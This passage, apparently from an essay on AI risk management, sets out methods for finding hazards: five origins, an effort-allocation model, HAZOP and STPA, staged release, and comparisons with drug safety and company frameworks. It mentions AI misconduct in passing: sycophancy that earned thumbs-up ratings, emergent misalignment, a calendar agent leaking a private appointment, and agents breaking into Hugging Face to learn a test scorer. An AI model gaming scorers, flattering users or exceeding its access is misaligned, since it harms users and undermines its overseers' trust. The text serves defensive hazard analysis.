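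A more serious objection is that having the information is often not enough, because the forecaster must also be able to use it with reasonable effort. Chen and colleagues' language models forecast poorly even when given the training data, and Franco and Gershenson's tester can fail even with a complete description of the agent.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the difference with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average score of 62.5%. One does worse as roads become more winding, so a passenger who knows the route can predict fairly well whether the trip will succeed. Another depends in the same way on fog. With two of the others, a passenger who knows the road and the weather exactly may still find no simple pattern in the failures. Average performance therefore does not show how well a passenger can predict failures from the available facts.

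This makes the account easy to defend unfairly, since anyone could call the information unusable whenever a forecast fails. To prevent this, researchers would have to state in advance what information each forecaster will receive. Hunter and colleagues did something close to this when they compared ways of predicting how a trait would spread.

A direct test would give some forecasters a system's parts list, a profile of its users or the results of a small trial run, and give others only a general description of the system. If the better-informed forecasters described hazard mechanisms no better than the others, the account would be wrong. If they did better by about the same amount on all five origins, the information would matter, but the origins would be a poor guide to where it was missing.

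## Where effort to identify hazards should go

A developer that can spare ten people for a month has to decide where they should look for hazards, and a regulator has to decide which searches to demand. The five origins might help both of them. The argument for using the origins as a guide has three premises:

1. A developer can tell which origins apply to a system before knowing any particular hazard.
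2. Some origins produce more surprises than others.
3. Effort spent on those origins finds more undiscovered harm than the same effort spent elsewhere.

If all three were true, most of the effort should go to composition, scale and generalization.

### Weak points in the argument

The origins are visible in advance, since anyone can check whether the hospital's agent reads outside letters or how many hospitals run it. But almost every agent has all five: an objective, somebody who would like to abuse it, other software around it, a number of users and a history of training. Agents differ only in the degree of each. For example, an agent that installs skills from a public registry gives a composition team far more to examine than one that reads a single database.

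A hazard with mixed origins also has no obvious owner. The flattery in GPT-4o involved objective, composition and scale. If OpenAI had assigned one team to each origin, each team could reasonably have left the problem to another.

In the ten cases, someone had described the mechanism beforehand equally often for each origin. Even a real difference would be hard to act on, because it wouldn't show why hazards from one origin surprised people more often. Perhaps few people had looked for them, and a little effort would find many more, or perhaps many people had looked but the hazards are hard to see, and more effort would find very few.

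People seem to miss hazards from composition mostly because few look for them. Only about three of the 65 classifications in the AI Risk Repository mention interactions among AI systems, yet a simple program found thousands of risky pairs in one registry of agent skills. Hazards from generalization seem hard to predict. Experts did not foresee emergent misalignment, and leading language models did little better than chance at predicting it even when they could read the training data. An extra week of searching would probably achieve more on composition than on generalization.

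### What a unit of effort is worth

Suppose that a class of undiscovered hazards will cause a total loss of L if nobody finds them, that each unit of effort finds the same fraction of whatever remains, and that people prevent every loss they foresee. Then e units of effort avert a loss of L(1 − exp(−k·e)), where k is the discovery rate.

In an invented example, the developer has ten units of effort to spend. Objective hazards have L = 40 and k = 0.5, so one unit finds about 39% of the remaining loss. Generalization hazards have L = 100 and k = 0.1, so one unit finds about 10%.

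The first unit averts a loss of 15.7 if it goes to objective hazards and 9.5 if it goes to generalization hazards. It should therefore go to objective hazards, even though the other class contains two and a half times as much loss. But objective hazards soon run short, and later units do more good in generalization. The best split is the one where a little more effort would be worth the same in either class. With x units on objective hazards, that means

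20·exp(−0.5x) = 10·exp(−0.1(10 − x)),

which gives x ≈ 2.8. The developer should spend 2.8 units on objective hazards and 7.2 on generalization hazards. If generalization hazards were five times harder to find, with k = 0.02, the best split would be 4.8 to 5.2.

| Effort on objective / generalization | Loss averted if k = 0.1 for generalization | Loss averted if k = 0.02 for generalization |
|---|---|---|
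| 10 / 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 4.8 / 5.2 | 77 | 46 |
| 2.8 / 7.2 | 81 | 44 |
| 0 / 10 | 63 | 18 |

A developer who put all their effort into the more surprising class would do badly in both cases. Choosing the wrong one of the two middle rows loses only about 6%, so a rough guess at k is good enough here as long as both classes get a fair share of the effort.

Better methods can be worth more than extra staff. If researchers raised the discovery rate for generalization hazards from 0.02 to 0.04, the developer could avert a loss of 56 with ten units of effort. With the old method, she would need nearly 16 units to do as well.

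A team can estimate how many hazards it has yet to find from how quickly its discoveries slow down. If it finds 20 hazards in the first week and 10 in the second, it is probably finding about half of the remaining hazards each week, so about 10 are left. But this estimate leaves out hazards that the team's method always misses, and those may matter most.

L is harder to estimate because it measures the damage from hazards nobody has found. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based only on past events leaves out the last two. The paper proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely and how costly each one is.

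American terrorism insurance provides a precedent. In 2024 the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect their process to correct exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because underwriters would give implausible scenarios a low probability. They support this with a mathematical model, but underwriters might be no better than anyone else at judging unprecedented events.

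### Searching the specification and the attacker's options

Each origin needs its own method, because the information that reveals a hazard lies in different places. Developers often start with a checklist. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues compiled a long catalogue of risk sources for this purpose in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024). They warn that it isn't exhaustive, and that the main difficulty at this stage is avoiding omissions.

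For objective hazards, the developer can work from the specification:

1. Write down everything that training or instructions reward, including signals from users.
2. For each reward, look for the easiest ways to earn it without doing the job.
3. Cross out those that the system has no means of carrying out.
4. Build a test for each of the rest.
5. Repeat the exercise whenever a reward changes.

If OpenAI had done this for users' thumbs-up ratings, the second step would almost certainly have produced "agree with the user". The work needs no trained model and takes hours rather than months, which is why objective hazards have a high k in the example. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) cites a survey of 51 experts in which 94% agreed that leading developers should assess risks before training, and 98% agreed that they should do so before release.

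Koessler and Schuett also recommend the fishbone method. The analyst starts with a harm, such as the death of the cardiac patient, and works backwards by repeatedly asking how it might occur, drawing each answer as a bone branching off the last. This can catch hazards that the list of rewards would miss, although Ziosi and colleagues note that it works poorly for causes that reinforce each other, such as competition between companies.

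For intent hazards, the developer builds a threat model and updates it whenever someone connects the system to something new. Here too, Meta's safety framework works backwards from an outcome, such as the fully automated break-in of a well-protected company network, to how an attacker might cause it and which abilities a model would have to supply. Testers can then check for those abilities.

### HAZOP and STPA

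Engineers have two well-established methods for finding hazards of composition. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed for their plants, examines a system one connection at a time. The team states what should pass through the connection, then applies a fixed set of guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "less", and asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. For the urgency score that the hospital's records send to the scheduling agent, the study might begin like this:

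| Guideword | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The record contains no urgency score | The agent treats the patient as not urgent |
| More | Two departments have each entered a score | The agent uses the lower one |
| Less | The score arrives without its date | The agent relies on an assessment from last month |

Applying the guideword "no" reveals the misread blank field almost immediately. The method also takes little effort. A system with 12 connections and seven guidewords requires 84 questions, and each new connection adds only seven more. However, the team considers one deviation at a time, so it can miss a hazard that requires two. Covering every pair of deviations would take 3,486 questions.

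System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to prevent, and treats an accident as a failure of control. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply its four steps to AI. The hospital could follow them as well:

1. List the losses, such as a patient's death, and the states of the system that could lead to them, such as an urgent patient waiting too long.
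2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives orders to each part and what information comes back. Here the surgeons oversee the agent, which controls the list.
3. For each order, ask whether harm could follow from not giving it, giving it unnecessarily, giving it at the wrong time, or keeping it in force for the wrong length of time. The agent might never move up a patient whose condition worsens, or might move up a patient who doesn't need it and displace one who does.
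4. Work out why each unsafe order might occur. A blank field, a doctored letter and a habit from the old hospital could all explain why the agent leaves an urgent patient where she is.

Barrett and colleagues expect errors in timing and duration to be especially troublesome for AI, because the system may act much faster than the people supervising it. They cite a study in which STPA revealed causes that less structured methods can miss, but they know of no method that guarantees a complete list. Their analysis covers one simple arrangement and leaves out systems with several interacting AI agents.

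*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals the appointment. No attacker is involved, and all three tools work correctly.

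The analysts ask who the agent affects and what each person values, then turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss, and colleagues value prompt notice, so a late email is also a loss. This produces two requirements, that emails contain only essential details and that the agent promptly tell every attendee about a change. Doshi and colleagues turn these into rules that other software can enforce without relying on the agent, then use a program to search for sequences of actions that break them. The program quickly found leaks without the rules, but found none with them within the limits of the search.

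This checks a mathematical model of the agent, and it depends on accurate labels for private data. Doshi and colleagues also chose a leak as their example before they began, so their analysis doesn't show that STPA would have led a fresh team to it. I still expect it would, because once someone has written down that the user values privacy, an obvious next question is what the user would not want colleagues to know.

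Both methods need a diagram, which doesn't exist for an agent that chooses its tools as it works. Ziosi and colleagues note that general-purpose AI strains techniques designed for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour. A developer can restore some of those boundaries by limiting the agent to a fixed set of tools.

### Staged release

Scale hazards appear only once people use a system, so developers have to look for them while it still has few users. They can release the system to a limited group, decide beforehand what would make them stop, monitor conversations, collect reports, and expand only if the results are good. Forecasts of rare behaviour can shorten this process, but only for failures that someone has already described.

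Suppose a model fails dangerously in one of every 100,000 conversations, and users report one failure in 20. The company needs about six million conversations for a 95% chance of receiving at least one report. At a billion conversations a day, that takes about nine minutes. But if the company then needs a day to find the fault, about 10,000 more failures will occur. If the release were limited to six million conversations a day, about 60 more would occur while the company looked for the fault.

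A staged release won't reveal every hazard of this kind. A trial in three hospitals would not show the overcrowding at the surgical centre, because its 40 places don't run out until the 21st hospital joins. The developer would have to simulate the later stages to find it. A two-week trial also won't show harm that builds up over months.

Reports from other companies help because a company can learn about hazards from incidents it hasn't had itself. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks. Three stood out as effective and feasible: sharing reports of safety incidents and security information, pre-release audits by outsiders, and pre-release risk assessments. These are opinions about what would work, and nobody had measured the effects. Ziosi and colleagues add that past incidents cannot represent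 those that haven't happened yet.

### Trial runs and open-ended audits

Small experiments have predicted generalization better than reasoning has, so developers should first train a cheaper model on the same data. They should also train a control model on harmless data to account for general drift. They can compare the two models on a broad set of traits, including many that seem irrelevant.

To find behaviours that nobody thought to measure, she can ask auditors to explore the trial model without telling them what to look for, then turn whatever they find into a test for the full model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review that sorts benchmarks by how well people know and understand the risks they cover, counts only two that address entirely unforeseen behaviour.

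An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), testers often miss flaws, especially when they have limited access or resources. The results also depend on who the testers are, what instructions they receive, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use.

A developer could measure how good her auditors are by planting flaws in some models without telling them. If they found three of ten in a week, their discovery rate would be about 0.36 a week. Their rate for real flaws would probably be lower, because somebody thought of each planted flaw, and she most wants to find flaws nobody has thought of.

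### The precedent of drug safety

Since the 1970s, pharmacologists have made a similar distinction between type A drug reactions, which follow from what a drug does in the body, and type B reactions, which do not. Warfarin prevents blood clots, so anyone who understands the drug can predict that too much of it will cause bleeding. But knowing how penicillin kills bacteria doesn't help predict that it will send a few patients into allergic shock. Type A reactions make up roughly 80% of the total by the usual estimate, but type B reactions are more likely to kill.

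Companies look for type A reactions before approval by raising the dose and watching for an excess of the expected effect. Many type B reactions are too rare to find this way, because a new drug has typically been tested on only a few thousand people. If 3,000 patients take it and none has a particular reaction, the reaction's true rate could still be up to one in 1,000, by the rule of three. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a 26% chance of appearing in a trial of that size, but it will affect about 100 people once a million have taken the drug.

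So regulators keep monitoring medicines after approval. Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported in 2017 that of the 222 new medicines the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2001 and 2010, 71 (32%) later had a safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a new warning of the most serious type, or a public safety notice. The first problem typically emerged about four years after approval. Some of these problems were probably type A reactions, so the figure doesn't count only unpredictable ones.

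An unpredictable drug reaction can also become predictable. Abacavir, a drug for HIV, caused a dangerous allergic reaction in about one patient in 20, and doctors could not tell who was at risk. Researchers then linked the reaction to a gene variant. In a trial published in 2008, testing patients for the variant before treatment cut confirmed reactions from 2.7% to zero. The reaction had looked unpredictable because doctors lacked one piece of information about each patient, which fits the idea that foresight depends on where the relevant information is.

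Regulators still look for type A reactions as well as type B. They require dose studies before approval and monitoring afterwards, because each method finds reactions the other misses. AI developers can copy this approach, but AI systems differ from drugs in ways that limit the comparison. Carpenter and colleagues point out that doctors already know what liver damage looks like, so the question for a new drug is mostly how often it will cause that damage. An AI system may cause a kind of harm that nobody has listed. A chatbot's maker may also change it overnight, whereas a drug stays the same after approval.

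### What regulators and companies do now

The European Union's main rules for the most capable models are in its AI Act, and a Code of Practice explains how to follow them. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the Code as voluntary but the default way for a company to show that it complies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a provider has to identify a model's large-scale risks before each major release, estimate them, and reduce them until they are acceptable.

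The Code requires every such provider to consider four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the AI itself. The first three mostly concern attackers. Providers must also look for other risks, but the four named ones get more work. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes efforts to build safety benchmarks for the same four.

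Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a response to the Code's first draft, argued that heavy effort on the named categories would leave too few resources for risks with better recent evidence. The final text does more for the other origins than the list of four implies. In the part reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognize that they should consider reasonably foreseeable integrations of a model into other software and project current adoption rates forward. They also agree to run lighter tests at set points, which may include increases in the number of users, and to monitor models after release.

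The chairs who led the drafting assumed that these provisions would apply to only about five to 15 providers. The Code covers models, not the products that others build with them, so a small company that connects a model to hospital records would fall outside it. The chairs also complained that it was "nobody's job" at the EU's AI Office to scan the frontier of AI development, and asked for a dedicated foresight unit.

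Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest with 34%. On commitments to look for previously unknown risks, nine developers scored 0% and the other three at most 10%. Amazon and G42 mentioned that testing by outsiders or specialists might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for emerging ones.

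Companies did slightly better on looking for new risks after release. Meta scored 50% for workshops and regular threat modelling, and Cohere scored the same for continuous monitoring that mainly concerns security. Most of the others scored 10% or less. OpenAI's first framework promised a team to identify new categories of risk, but its later framework dropped that promise. The later framework also requires a risk to be measurable, among other criteria, before OpenAI tracks it. Requiring measurability is sensible for setting thresholds, but it excludes hazards that nobody has described.

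The scores measure written promises, and companies may do more than they promise. OpenAI's researchers, for instance, have shown that an automated search of simulated conversations can find new kinds of failure. Companies may also have reason to promise little, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. A vague framework is therefore safer for the company than a precise one. But if no document requires a search, a company can end it without anyone outside noticing. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues worked, helped write G42's framework.

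Two frameworks changed while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both lost marks as a result. Google DeepMind's third version refers only to "post-market monitoring", whereas the second listed the information that monitoring should use, such as misuse incidents and updated threat models. xAI's August 2025 version replaced several firm commitments with things the company "may" do. Anthropic's score is out of date because the company published a new policy in February 2026, after the scoring. The new policy dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, though Anthropic explained its reasons at length. METR has published an example framework, based mainly on the Code, with sections on exploratory evaluation and open-ended testing, which a company could use as a starting point if it wanted to commit to searching for unknown hazards.

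### Hazards that people already know about

One objection to searching for hazards is that many foreseen hazards hurt people anyway because nobody acts on them. An engineer warned about the stuck valve more than a year before the Three Mile Island accident. Websites remained open to SQL injection for years after programmers knew how to prevent it. Stelling and colleagues found that measures against loss of control, a risk that researchers have discussed for decades, were the weakest part of companies' plans for reducing risk, with a median score of 6%.

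The model can include repairs as a third use of effort. Suppose that known but unfixed hazards have L = 60 and that effort spent fixing them works at a rate of 0.3 per unit. With ten units in total and k = 0.1 for generalization, the best split is 2.3 units for finding objective hazards, 4.3 for finding generalization hazards and 3.4 for repairs. If a company fixes only half of the hazards its searchers find, their work is worth half as much, which strengthens the case for repairs.

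The other objection is that the most serious hazards may belong to classes that people foresaw long ago. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) identifies misuse and crime, the reliability of information, and critical systems as the areas under the greatest current pressure, and adds that catastrophic risks could have severe consequences. In the model, a class with L = 1,000 would receive all ten units even if its discovery rate were only 0.05, because the tenth unit would avert a loss of about 31, while the first unit on objective hazards would avert 15.7.

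That conclusion depends on the guess of 1,000. A forecaster can make almost any class of hazard seem to deserve the most effort by imagining a large enough disaster, which is a good reason to have different people write the scenarios and estimate the losses. But I think the objection is basically right, and a developer should budget according to how much harm she could prevent, whatever its origin.

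The origins still have a use within a class that everyone has foreseen, because a familiar harm can arrive by an unfamiliar route. They can work like the guidewords in a HAZOP study. A team that is already worried about cyberattacks could ask these questions:

| Origin | Question about cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Objective | Would breaking into a system help the model earn a higher score? |
| Intent | Which targets can attackers now afford that they used to ignore? |
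| Composition | Which of the agent's tools would together let it reach someone else's network? |
| Scale | What could a thousand copies do that one could not? |
| Generalization | Has training on security exercises made the model probe systems that nobody asked it to test? |

A team that asked only about attackers would not have foreseen the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which agents broke in mainly to learn how their test's scorer worked. The questions about objectives and scale lead fairly directly to it, but it is easy to write good questions after the event. A better test would be to answer the same five questions now for weapons, manipulation and loss of control, date the answers, and check in a few years whether any of them described a mechanism that nobody else had described.
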